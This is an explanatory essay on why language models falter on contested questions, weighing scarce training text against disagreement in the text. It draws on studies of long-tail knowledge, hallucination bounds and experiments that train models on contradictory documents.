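# Why Language Models Struggle on Contested Questions: Too Little Training Data or Too Little Human Agreement

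## What are the two explanations, and what would count as a failure?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people ask them all sorts of questions, including contested ones, on which informed people or published sources give incompatible answers. Models often handle contested questions badly, and there are two main explanations. One is that the models had too little relevant text to learn from. The other is that they had plenty, but it contained conflicting answers.

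Quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at very small scales, is a good example because physicists have been writing about it for a century. They agree on the calculations but not on what they mean. A 2025 survey by the journal Nature received more than 1,100 replies from researchers in the field. According to Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, 36% favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, the practical approach that courses often teach. Another 17% preferred views in which the theory describes only our knowledge, and 15% chose many-worlds, in which every possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe.

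### How a model can get it wrong

A model asked which interpretation of quantum mechanics is right might get a settled point wrong in its answer. Two entangled particles stay correlated even thousands of kilometres apart. Physicists dispute whether one really influences the other, but the correlation can't be used to send a message faster than light. If the model says it can, that is an ordinary mistake, even though the question the user asked is contested.

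The model might also present only one side. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* calls this "asymmetric coverage" and counts it as a fault when several legitimate viewpoints exist and the user has not asked for a one-sided account. False certainty is a separate problem, though the two often occur together. Only 24% of the physicists in the Nature survey thought their favourite interpretation was correct; the others considered it merely adequate, or useful in some circumstances. So a model that flatly asserts the Copenhagen view expresses more certainty than most people who work on the subject.

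A model's position can also be unstable, meaning that its answer depends on how the user phrases the question. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) measured this for political surveys with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two sets of answers match completely and 0 when they match no more than they would by chance. GPT 5.4 averaged 0.80 across small rewordings of the prompt, but only 0.55 when the prompt had it answer as a language model. The older GPT-4o scored 0.96 and 0.82, so newer models are not necessarily more stable on this measure.

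Hedging is harder to judge. An answer like "there are many perspectives on this" is empty if it leaves out who holds them and why, and a refusal without a good reason is worse. But some hedging is accurate. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) compared models with three human annotators on questions of legal philosophy. For most models, the most common mismatch was that the model answered "Unknown/Hard to Say" where an annotator took a side. Every model chose that option more often when the annotators disagreed, and most often when all three gave different answers, which suggests that the models weren't simply evading the questions.

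Finally, the reasoning can be thin, as when a model lists the right positions but shows little understanding of how they differ. The evidence for this is mostly experts' impressions. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog rates current models' philosophical answers below those of doctoral students but above those of most undergraduates. This is one person's judgement, but it is specific enough to be worth testing.

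### Four kinds of contested question

What counts as a failure depends on the type of question. Sometimes published sources conflict on a plain fact, such as the population of a city. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) sorts such conflicts by whether the sources differ in date, in scope or definition, or in measurement, or contradict each other outright. In many of these cases, both figures are right about slightly different things, and a good answer gives both and explains why they differ.

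An unresolved expert question is different because nobody has the answer yet. The interpretation of quantum mechanics is probably one of these, because 58% of the survey's respondents expected experiments to help decide between the viable approaches. The best a model can do is describe the positions experts still hold, give a rough idea of how much support each has, and state the settled physics correctly.

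People can agree on every fact and still disagree about values. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, asks whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs for medical experiments. He doubts that there is a single correct way to extend our existing moral practices to that case. He also points out that in ethics we never get the empirical feedback that would show a consensus to be right.

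Some questions may also have no answer. Nature asked whether an unobserved electron passes through both slits in the double-slit experiment. Of the respondents, 31% said it does, 14% said it doesn't, and 48% said the question was meaningless. A model that answers "yes" or "no" contradicts nearly half of the respondents without mentioning their position.

The borders between these kinds are disputed (many philosophers think that value questions have correct answers), but the sorting still matters in practice. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025), a survey of research on conflicting information, argues that models should ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous, reason over the evidence when factual sources contradict each other, and give a balanced account when people differ in opinion. Giving a balanced answer to a question with a known answer would also be a failure.

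### How a model learns from text

Training usually has two stages. In the first, pretraining, developers take a huge body of text drawn largely from the internet, called the training corpus, and have the model predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. The model's parameters start out random, so its first predictions are useless. A formula called the loss penalises the model for giving a low probability to the token that actually came next, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that penalty. Nothing in this procedure marks any sentence in the corpus as true. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5, given the words "the best type of pet is a", assigned a probability of 59.49% to "dog", 18.74% to "cat" and 0.72% to "horse". These probabilities reflect the range of things people write about pets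 rather than a single view held by the model.

In post-training, developers train this predictor further on human ratings, on written examples of good responses, or on answers that they can check, so that it follows instructions and is informative and polite. This stage can change how a model handles disputes without adding any knowledge about them. Raters who like confident answers could push a model towards false certainty, and a policy of staying neutral could push it towards empty hedging. A finished chatbot's bad answers may therefore come from post-training as well as from the corpus.

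### What more data can remove, and what it can't

The difference between scarce text and divided text has an exact form in information theory. Let p be the distribution of answers in the record, meaning the share of documents that give each answer, and let q be the model's distribution over the same answers. Then

expected prediction loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p), the entropy of the record, measures how divided the record is. It equals the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over the possible answers, in bits. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model is from the record. It equals the sum of p × log₂(p/q) over the same answers, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) gives the same identity for next-word prediction and concludes that no model's loss on a large corpus can be lower than the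 entropy.

If 70% of documents give answer A to a question (the dominant account) and 30% give answer B (the minority account), the entropy is 0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(1/0.3), or 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88 bits. If a model puts 90% on A and 10% on B, the KL term is 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.1), or about 0.22 bits. The table compares this model with one that matches the 70/30 split and one that puts equal weight on both answers.

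| Model's split between A and B | Entropy of the record | KL term | Expected loss | Most probable answer | Chance that two sampled answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 1.10 | A | 18% |
| 70/30 (perfect copy) | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 | A | 42% |
| 50/50 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1.00 | tie | 50% |

More data can shrink the values in the KL column. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) states that this term goes to zero if training progresses successfully. But more data of the same kind does not change the 0.88. Statisticians use "epistemic" for uncertainty that more data or a better model would remove, and "aleatoric" for uncertainty that remains after perfect learning.

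The last two columns matter more to a user than the loss does. If the model always states its most probable answer, the overconfident model and the perfect copy both answer A, so their answers are indistinguishable. If the model draws its answers at random from its distribution, the perfect copy contradicts itself in 42% of pairs of answers, more than twice as often as the overconfident model. So a model that has learned the record perfectly can still be one-sided or unstable, depending only on how its developers have it pick an answer.

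In real text, the entropy in the formula also includes the different ways of wording the same answer, which the example leaves out. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* notes that, without asking humans, one cannot tell how much of a model's loss on a given word is entropy and how much is the model's own error. Developers therefore can't tell from the loss curves they watch during training which explanation is right.

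A perfect copy also gives the state of opinion, which is not the same as the truth. As Krestnikov (2026) writes in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, "models compress text, not reality". *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) shows how good such a copy can be. In its experiment, a language model simulated populations of physicists and philosophers of science and rated 30 statements. On average, the simulated ratings were within 8.4% of the real physicists' and 8.9% of the real philosophers'. That is impressive as polling, but it doesn't show which of the philosophers are right.

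But a model might do better than copy. Queloz discusses the hope of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that true statements form a connected "web of truth" that false ones don't fit into. If so, a model could keep the claims that fit with everything else and discard the rest, as a detective might with testimony from lying witnesses. Queloz accepts that this could work in principle where truths support one another, as they do in geography. He doubts that it would work for values, where two sound principles can conflict. It doesn't obviously help with quantum interpretation either, since the interpretations broadly predict the same results and so fit the evidence about equally well.

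It also matters whether missing context could settle the question. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, divides the gap between a model and perfect reliability into a resolvable part, which extra information in the prompt could close, and a subjective part, which nothing can close because the correct output has no fixed value. A conflict over a city's population is mostly resolvable, since naming the year and the boundary often settles it, while a value dispute may be mostly subjective. Unresolved expert questions fit neither part well, because they may have a fixed answer but the information that would reveal it doesn't exist yet. The paper is theoretical, and its benchmark evidence is only suggestive.

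### Where the disagreement comes from

In their survey, Liu and Roth trace conflicts to three sources. The first is the web itself, where one study they cite found conflicting evidence for 25% of unambiguous factual questions typed into Google. The second is unclear questions. One dataset they describe showed that over half of the questions people naturally ask are ambiguous (which COVID-19 vaccine "our government" authorised first depends on the government). The third is honest differences of opinion, along with news outlets that stress some facts over others.

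Human annotators, who label and rate training examples, also introduce conflicts. They disagree about whether a sentence is offensive, or even whether one sentence follows from another, and some of this disagreement reflects who they are rather than carelessness. Developers often keep only the majority label. The survey reports that models trained this way struggle on the examples that divided the annotators, and that training on the full spread of labels consistently works better. In terms of the formula, a majority vote turns a 70/30 record into a 100/0 one before training, so the model may accurately learn a certainty that is false.

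The remaining conflicts appear when people use the model. A document in the prompt may contradict what the model learned in training, or the model may answer differently when a question is paraphrased or asked in another language. These are mostly symptoms, and the survey does not establish how much of this instability comes from disagreement in the training text.

### The two explanations

According to the scarcity explanation, models fail on contested questions because they had too little relevant text to learn from. *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, a forum post written when image generators drew hands with six fingers, argues that this is true of philosophy, where good writing is scarce, makes up a low share of the training data, and cannot be produced quickly. The post also says that good philosophy is hard to recognise. That point is closer to the rival checkability explanation,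 that models fail because there is no reliable test of their answers to train against.

On the disagreement explanation, models fail because the relevant texts disagree, however many there are. *The philosophical misconception behind the LLM cult*, a blog essay, argues that science is a debate, so no scientific corpus is consistent, and that a statistical model of an inconsistent corpus will give one answer or its opposite depending on the prompt. The essay adds that merging two confident claims yields "a confident contradiction, not doubt", and concludes that scaling alone cannot fix this.

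That conclusion seems too strong. The corpus also contains text about the dispute, including the report of the Nature survey, and a model that has learned from such text could describe the split instead of taking one side. The entropy limits how well a model can predict which side the next document will take, but it doesn't prevent the model from telling a user that people disagree. The disagreement explanation therefore also needs a reason why the model gives one of the competing answers when it could describe the dispute.

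The two explanations make different predictions. Suppose developers collect ten times as much text on a question, and the new text divides just as the old text did. If scarcity is the problem, the model's answers should get clearly better. If disagreement is the problem, the model should settle at the split in the text and remain as one-sided or unstable as before. Developers could also compare questions with equal exposure, meaning that the same number of training documents state each position. Answers should be worse on questions where those positions conflict if disagreement is the full explanation, but not if scarcity is.

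One could also ask the model to argue for the minority account. A model that learned both accounts well should do this competently, even if it never gives the minority view unprompted, while a model trained on too little of the minority account should do it badly. Thin reasoning is therefore better evidence of scarcity, and fluent but one-sided answers are better evidence of disagreement.

Both explanations can be true of the same question. Suppose one dispute has ten documents, split seven to three, and another has ten thousand, split seven thousand to three thousand. The entropy is 0.88 bits in both. But in the smaller dispute, the model has only three documents from which to learn the minority position, and it may well end up at 90/10 instead of 70/30 because it barely learned that the position exists. Minority positions are often scarce in the training data too, so a study that only compares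 popular views with unpopular ones varies both a view's share of support and the amount of data about it.

Text on quantum interpretation and ethics is plentiful, so the scarcity explanation must be that good text is scarce, and people can disagree about which text is good. A commenter on the hands post raised this problem, noting that analytic philosophers and admirers of Jacques Derrida each regard the other side's work as bad philosophy, or as not philosophy at all. If both groups filtered the same library, they would produce different training sets, each of them small.

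## How much of a model's error does scarce text explain?

The best evidence for the scarcity explanation comes from questions with undisputed answers, such as where the poet Dante was born. Published sources agree on Florence, so if a model names another city, conflicting text is unlikely to be the reason. Researchers can count how many documents contain the answer to such a question and check whether models do better when more documents contain it.

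### Counting the documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, did this for 2.1 terabytes of text, including the collections behind several open models. A program tagged the people, places and things named in each document. For each quiz question, the researchers counted the documents that named both its subject and its answer, so a page that mentioned both Dante and Florence counted as relevant to the Dante question.

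The count of relevant documents is a rough measure. When the researchers read one relevant document for each of 300 questions, they found that only 33% contained enough to answer the question, while another 27% contained some useful information. Simpler counts did worse. Among questions with fewer than five relevant documents, the number of pages naming just the subject, or just the answer, did not correlate with accuracy.

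On TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, the largest model tested, the 176-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, had an accuracy of 25% on questions with about ten relevant documents in its training text and above 55% on those with about 10,000. Other models and a second set of questions, Natural Questions, showed the same trend. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM was over four times as accurate as the smallest. So a small model can fail on a fact that its training text repeats many times, and even the largest BLOOM missed a good share of the well-covered questions.

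Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about obscure things are simply harder, and found that they were, if anything, easier for anyone who had the necessary background text. Human raters who had that text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Models showed the opposite pattern without the text, but matched the human pattern when given the right Wikipedia paragraph.

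### Deleting documents and adding them

A correlation could have another cause, so the researchers ran a deletion experiment. They trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web text. They sorted TriviaQA questions into bins by how many relevant documents C4 contained (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on), picked 100 questions from each bin, and deleted every relevant document for those questions. This removed about 30% of C4, and they trained a second model on the rest.

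On questions with many relevant documents, the second model did much worse than the first. On questions with few, the two models scored about the same, because the first was already bad at those questions. The causal evidence therefore comes mostly from well-covered facts. It shows that a model does worse on those facts when the relevant text is removed from its training data, but not how much another fifty documents would improve its accuracy on a rare fact.

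The deletion also meant that the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. The researchers responded by comparing the models only on the affected questions, but this doesn't remove the general decline. A comparison on untouched questions would have measured it. Still, a slight overall decline could hardly explain the large drop on well-covered questions.

Adding invented facts to the training data is a cleaner test, because models couldn't have learned them elsewhere. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes mixing 2,048 of these facts, such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles", into pretraining text at controlled rates. Models that never saw a fact scored around chance on multiple-choice questions about it. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from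 10 to 100 helped about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

However, a model can see a fact in training and still not store it well enough to use it when someone asks in different words. In the experiments in *The Cost of Compression* (2026), models also learned invented facts, but their recall got worse as they had more facts to store. They began to fail on reworded questions before direct ones.

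### What has happened since

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to make up for scarce text. On Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its parameter count. Extending that line, they estimated that matching human accuracy would take more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM has. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure, one quadrillion (10¹⁵), for competitive accuracy on rare questions. Collecting more text also seemed unlikely to help much, because a fivefold increase usually brought only small gains and facts that were rare in one collection tended to be rare in the others.

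Recent work still finds that models answer a question more accurately when the answer appears more often in their training data. *NanoKnow* (2026) found that nanochat, a language model with an open training corpus, was more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers appeared in more than fifty documents as on questions whose answers appeared in one to five. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses the link between model size and knowledge of rare facts to estimate how many parameters closed models have.

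But the extrapolation now looks too pessimistic. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For each fact, they gave the model the article's text up to just before the answer and checked whether it could supply the answer. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 could do so for 95–98% of the facts, which the researchers took as evidence that the models had stored those facts.

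Recalling the facts was harder. A model counted as knowing a fact only if it could answer four questions about it without the article, two of them in reverse (for example, which band first played at a certain club, as well as where the band first played). The same models failed this test on roughly a quarter to a third of the facts when they answered without reasoning first, and on 11–12% when they reasoned.

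Gemini-3-Pro still did worse on rare facts. It had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages, compared with 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. This suggests that scarce text now makes a fact hard to recall more often than it keeps the model from storing it.

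The two studies measure different things. Calderon and colleagues used page views as a stand-in for rarity, but even an obscure Wikipedia page may have copies elsewhere in the training text. Kandpal's extrapolation changed only the number of parameters, whereas developers have since changed their data and training methods too. The newer results therefore show that much of the problem with rare facts could be solved without the 10¹⁸ parameters extrapolated from the trend for BLOOM models, but not that the problem is gone.

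### A lower limit on wrong guesses

For some facts, theory sets a minimum on the error that scarce text causes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) studied facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Knowing a million other people's birthdays doesn't help a model work out Einstein's, so it has to guess unless it learned the date from text.

Suppose a corpus contains 100 statements of people's birthdays. Eighty are about celebrities whose birthdays come up repeatedly, and twenty are about people whose birthday appears only once, perhaps in an obituary. With so many people appearing just once, the corpus has probably missed many others. Alan Turing found that the share of items that appear exactly once is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. So about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays the corpus never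 gives. A model has to guess these birthdays, and about 364 guesses in 365 will be wrong. If it makes statements about such people as often as real text does, its error rate on birthdays will be about 20%.

The formal version of this argument says that, with probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training statements, and s is the share of them that are the only statement answering their question. E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is, meaning how far its probabilities are from the actual frequencies. The same theorem shows that some perfectly calibrated model can get close to the limit. With s at 20% and δ at zero, the formulas give these values:

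| Birthday statements in the corpus | Error rate can't be lower than | Some calibrated model does at least as well as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The table holds s fixed to show how the correction terms shrink. If developers collected more statements about the same people, s and the limit would both fall, but s might not fall at all if the new statements were mostly about new people.

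The result depends on several assumptions. Each correct answer must be random and independent of the others, so that no fact offers a clue to another. There must be only one way to write each fact, and the training text must contain no errors. The model must also be reasonably well calibrated, which pretraining tends to ensure because a model with a large δ could reduce its loss by rescaling its probabilities. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that simulations by Miao and Kearns support the predicted link between novel facts in training and false statements. It also notes that the theory separates arbitrary facts from systematic ones, which follow from underlying rules.

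The theorem's lower limit on errors from scarce text applies to a well-calibrated pretrained model, and post-training can bring the finished chatbot's error rate below it. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a false birthday, though it would be badly calibrated and not much use. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work for a general audience, argues that hallucinations (confident, plausible falsehoods) are not inevitable because models can decline to answer when they are uncertain.

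### Errors that more text would repeat

Real training text contains errors, and models copy them. Kalai and colleagues list this as a separate cause of error under the heading "Garbage in, Garbage out" and don't try to quantify it. Unlike guessing, this problem isn't reduced by adding more text from similar sources. If 30% of the documents about someone's birthday give the wrong date, ten times as many such documents would leave that share, and the entropy of the dates, unchanged.

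Even on questions with a known answer, scarce text explains only part of a model's error. Kalai and colleagues point out that post-training reduces some errors that models copy from their training data, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Developers can correct these because they know the claims are false, but they can't do the same for interpretations of quantum mechanics because they don't know which are false.

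### Recognising an answer before being able to give it

The experiments so far mostly treat a model as either right or wrong about a fact. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a stage in between. They trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as a drug called Hoibalbali curing Blue Striped Axzazari disease, with each fact worded in ten different sentences. They tested the models after each pass through the data. For some questions the model had to name the cure, and for others it had to judge whether a given cure was correct.

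The models learned to recognise correct answers before they could produce them. Partway through training, a model could do well above chance at judging proposed answers while producing almost none itself. Recognition also lasted longer. When the researchers continued training on unrelated facts, the models quickly lost the ability to produce the invented answers, but their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and then levelled off. (Replacing an answer with a new one left models accepting both, which belongs with the effects of contradictory training documents.)

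The researchers looked for the same stages in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, whose training text they couldn't control. They asked about events from 2002 to 2024: S&P 500 closing prices, which get heavy press coverage, basketball scores, which get less, and winning lottery numbers, which get almost none after the draw. With very little coverage, the models could neither produce nor recognise the answer. With more, they could recognise it but often not produce it, and with the most coverage they could do both. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, but it accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

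The three subjects differ in more than coverage, which weakens this comparison. For example, a lottery answer requires several correct numbers, while a closing price is a single figure. The trend over the years within each subject is more convincing, since the form of the answer stays the same and recent events generally have more coverage. The controlled experiment added the facts in short, clear sentences to models that had already finished pretraining, so its results may not apply to learning from ordinary web pages.

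In the study, raising GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium left the share of answers it could produce at 45%, whereas Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that their reasoning models couldn't recall directly. The results may differ because Calderon's group compared reasoning with no reasoning, and a small amount provides most of the benefit. It may also be that scores and lottery numbers were never stored well enough for reasoning to recover them.

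The middle stage suggests a test for contested questions. If a model can pick out the minority account's main argument from a list but can't produce it without one, it has probably learned that account only partly. An open-ended question alone would make it look as if the model had never come across the argument.

### The marks of scarcity, and their limits

When a model lacks text about a fact, its wrong answers tend to vary. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. When asked for the title of his dissertation, three chatbots each invented a different one. An error copied from training text would usually produce the same wrong answer more than once.

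Scatter isn't a perfect sign, though. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash made the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. For stock prices, they wrongly rejected the same correct statements at more than twice the expected rate. The models might have learned the same errors from similar text, or the same dates might have been difficult for both. Shared failures on yes-or-no questions aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

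Another sign that scarce text caused an error is that the model corrects it when given the missing document, as Kandpal's models did with the right Wikipedia paragraph. The most direct sign is that accuracy improves when a fact appears more often in training. The invented facts show this most clearly because the researchers chose the number of exposures.

These results can't show that scarcity is the cause of models' errors on contested questions, because the studies excluded disagreement as far as they could. Kandpal and colleagues used trivia with accepted answers. Calderon and colleagues discarded any fact if a web search returned several answers to a question about it. Davidson's team checked that their invented facts didn't conflict, and Kalai's theorem assumes that every training statement is valid. These were sensible choices for studying how models learn facts.

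Kalai's limit is also uninformative when a question has only a few possible answers. With two rival answers, one right and one wrong, E is 1 and the term 2/E is 2. This makes the lower limit on the error rate negative, so every model satisfies it. The paper has other results for multiple-choice questions, but they don't link errors to facts that appear only once.

Counting documents is also harder for contested questions. A page that mentions both quantum mechanics and the many-worlds interpretation may be defending many-worlds or attacking it, and Kandpal's method would count it either way. Researchers would have to record which side each document takes. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether a model improved because it had more text or because the new text favoured one side.

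Giving the model a document also fails to show whether scarce text caused its error. If a user supplies a chapter defending the Copenhagen interpretation and the model then endorses Copenhagen, it may only be following the chapter. If the user supplies good chapters from both sides and the answer improves, the model may have lacked the arguments, or it may have already learned them but not presented them together until the chapters prompted it to.

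Scattered answers are still useful evidence if researchers examine their content. A model that perfectly copies a divided record can also give contradictory answers, but they will be positions that people hold. DeepSeek's dates for Kalai's birthday were guesses with no such support. If a model attributes a different claim to many-worlds each time, and none of the theory's defenders make those claims, it probably learned too little about many-worlds. If it switches between accurate statements of Copenhagen and many-worlds, a shortage of text is a much less likely explanation.

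## What does a model learn when its training documents contradict each other?

To test the disagreement explanation directly, researchers have to put contradictions into the training text. Krestnikov did this with mathematics, where a computer can check which answer is right. His program generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with step-by-step solutions in English. Every problem appeared twice in the training corpus, once solved correctly and once with an error, and nothing marked which solution was right. He trained small models from scratch on this text alone, so they couldn't have learned the answers anywhere else.

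He used two kinds of error. In the random version, one step contains an arbitrary slip, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11, and the slip varies from problem to problem. In the coherent version, the errors in each type of problem all follow the same rule. For example, a(b + c) always becomes ab + c instead of ab + ac, so 2 × (3 + 4) comes out as 10 rather than 14. Both versions have the same number of problems and the same ratio of right to wrong solutions, and differ only in the pattern of the errors.

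### Why head-to-head tests mislead

Researchers usually test which answer a model favours by comparing the probabilities it gives to the correct solution and to one wrong solution. If the correct solution gets the higher probability in most of these comparisons, the model seems to favour true answers.

Suppose half the solutions to some type of problem are correct and the other half are split evenly among four errors. A model that only copies these frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.125. The correct solution is then four times as likely as any one error, even though the model puts half of its probability on wrong answers.

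Krestnikov avoids this by counting all the false answers together:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false) over every possible false solution)

In the example, the score is 0.5 / (0.5 + 4 × 0.125), or 0.500. A model that copies the frequencies in its training data gets this score however many forms the error takes, so only a score above 0.500 shows that training favoured the correct answer. Calculating the score requires a complete list of possible errors, which the researcher could produce because his own program generated them, with an average of 12 possible errors per problem.

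The same arithmetic applies to opinions. Suppose the training text on quantum mechanics divided as the physicists in the Nature survey did, with 36% for the Copenhagen interpretation and smaller shares for its rivals. A model that always gave its most probable answer would always give Copenhagen, even though 64% of the text didn't favour it, because support for the rivals was divided.

### Random errors and coherent errors

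The table gives the results for the four main model sizes. A model that copied frequencies would score 50% in both share columns.

| Parameters | Share for correct answer, random errors | Head-to-head wins for correct answer, random errors | Share for correct answer, coherent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
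| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

The 86-million-parameter model answered correctly nine percentage points more often than copying would produce. A second corpus, made with a different problem generator, gave almost the same result (59.4%). The effect looks about four times as large in the head-to-head test, at 37 points above chance.

The smaller models showed no preference for the truth on this corpus. Small models also put probability on wrong answers that never appeared in training, so their low scores don't mean they preferred errors. When Krestnikov trained models on a related corpus with no errors, the largest assigned 99.7% of the probability to correct answers, but the smallest assigned only 64.1%. On the second corpus, models with 12 million or more parameters preferred the truth, so it is still unclear how large a model has to be to show this preference.

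The correct answer had no advantage over the coherent errors in the table at any size. Its share was slightly under 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to be more probable. On problems where both solutions had the same length, its share was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

Larger models gave similar results. Krestnikov trained models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters and tested them on new problems, so they couldn't succeed by memorising solutions. After training on error-free text, they assigned 96–99% of the probability to correct answers. This fell to 55–57% when half of the training solutions contained random errors, and to 49–51% when half followed a coherent false rule.

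This is good causal evidence for the disagreement explanation. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the error-free corpora also contained about twice as many correct solutions. But a shortage of correct solutions wouldn't explain why the models trained on coherent errors ended up so close to 50%, the rate an accurate copy of the corpus would give.

Models also favor coherent errors more when those errors are more common. The smallest model gave the false answer the higher probability in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions were false, and in 90% when 80% were false. Comparing the two answers directly is fair because a coherent rule produces only one false answer per problem. When the errors were random, models could still favor the correct answer even if wrong solutions outnumbered correct ones. With four wrong solutions for every correct one, a model that only reproduced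 the proportions in its training data would score 20%, but the 86-million-parameter model scored 36.1%.

Models trained on random errors also did better than those trained on coherent errors when writing their own solutions. At 86 million parameters, they solved 52.8% of new problems, compared with 35.5%. Part of this gap arises because random errors are split among different wrong answers, as described above, so a model that always picks its most probable continuation can still reach the right one.

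Krestnikov also tried ordinary prose. In half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, he consistently swapped names, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The trained models gave the original paragraph the higher probability in 46–49% of pairs, which is no better than chance.

### Errors that a model can predict

Krestnikov first suspected that models favour truth because a single true rule takes less information to store than many unrelated errors. If so, a model should give the truth more probability when the competing false rule is more complicated. He ran two experiments to show this, but has since withdrawn the claim.

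In one experiment, he gave each type of problem two false rules instead of one and picked between them at random. The correct answer's head-to-head wins rose from 47% to 79%, but its share of the total probability barely moved, from 47.9% to 47.8%, because the model had split the same amount of probability between two false answers. In the other experiment, he made a false rule more complicated by increasing the number of constants it used from 1 to 64. In the 86-million-parameter model, the correct answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when measured only against the false answer in the corpus, but fell to 51.3% when measured against every answer the rule could have produced.

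He also withdrew the claims in the paper's first version that correct answers do worse than chance against coherent errors and that models of every size favor correct answers over random errors.

Whether the model can predict which error will appear does seem to matter. To test this, Krestnikov kept the list of possible false answers the same, at about 17.5 per problem, and changed only the rule for choosing among them. When the choice was random, a model with 474 million parameters gave the correct answer a 54.9% share, five points above the copying score. When the last digit of one number in the problem determined the error, which a model can learn, the share fell to 43.4%, seven points below the copying score. It was about 49% when the error depended on two or three digits, and 54.8% when it depended on every number in the problem, a rule the models never learned.

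Although the correct answer had only 43.4% of the total probability, it was still more likely than the selected error. It had 65.1% of the probability when only those two were compared, which implies that the selected error had roughly 23% of the total and the other false answers about a third. The model may simply have become less confident in the correct answer, as Krestnikov notes, and the two corpora didn't contain the same problems. The experiment shows that a predictable error can remove the truth's advantage, but not that it makes the false answer more likely than the correct one.

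The result for coherent errors has an exception. In the experiment with added constants, the simplest rule changes the first multiplication in every problem by the same amount. Although this rule is consistent, the correct answer kept a 55.6% share against it at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Unlike the other coherent rules, this one leaves the rest of each solution correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for why the rule lost probability.

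Another of Krestnikov's experiments suggests that linking a false rule to true statements can weaken it. When he tied problems containing coherent errors to checks from other areas of mathematics, the correct answer won 70.9% of head-to-head comparisons in the smallest model, up from 47.2%, and 60.5% in the largest, up from 51.4%. This resembles the "web of truth" that Queloz discusses, in which falsehoods don't fit with everything else. But Krestnikov didn't measure the full share here, so some of the rise may come from the same flaw that misled him before.

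### How the documents are written

Conflicting documents about invented people have no right answer, unlike those about mathematics, so researchers can use them to study what besides correctness makes a model favour one document over another. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) made up 1,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject and employer. They wrote two conflicting sets of facts about each person in different styles, with the same number of documents for each set. They then further trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, on both sets.

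The model gave the newspaper version a higher probability than the version written like a novel in 63.9% of tests. It also favored scientific reports over novels (61.8%), newspapers over social media posts (60.7%), and correctly spelled documents over misspelled ones (59.5%). Newspapers and scientific reports were about even. The model still favored newspapers over novels when the researchers wrote the test sentences like a novel, so it wasn't just matching the style of the test. The preference varied a lot by type of fact, from 80.1% for birth dates to 55.0% for employers.

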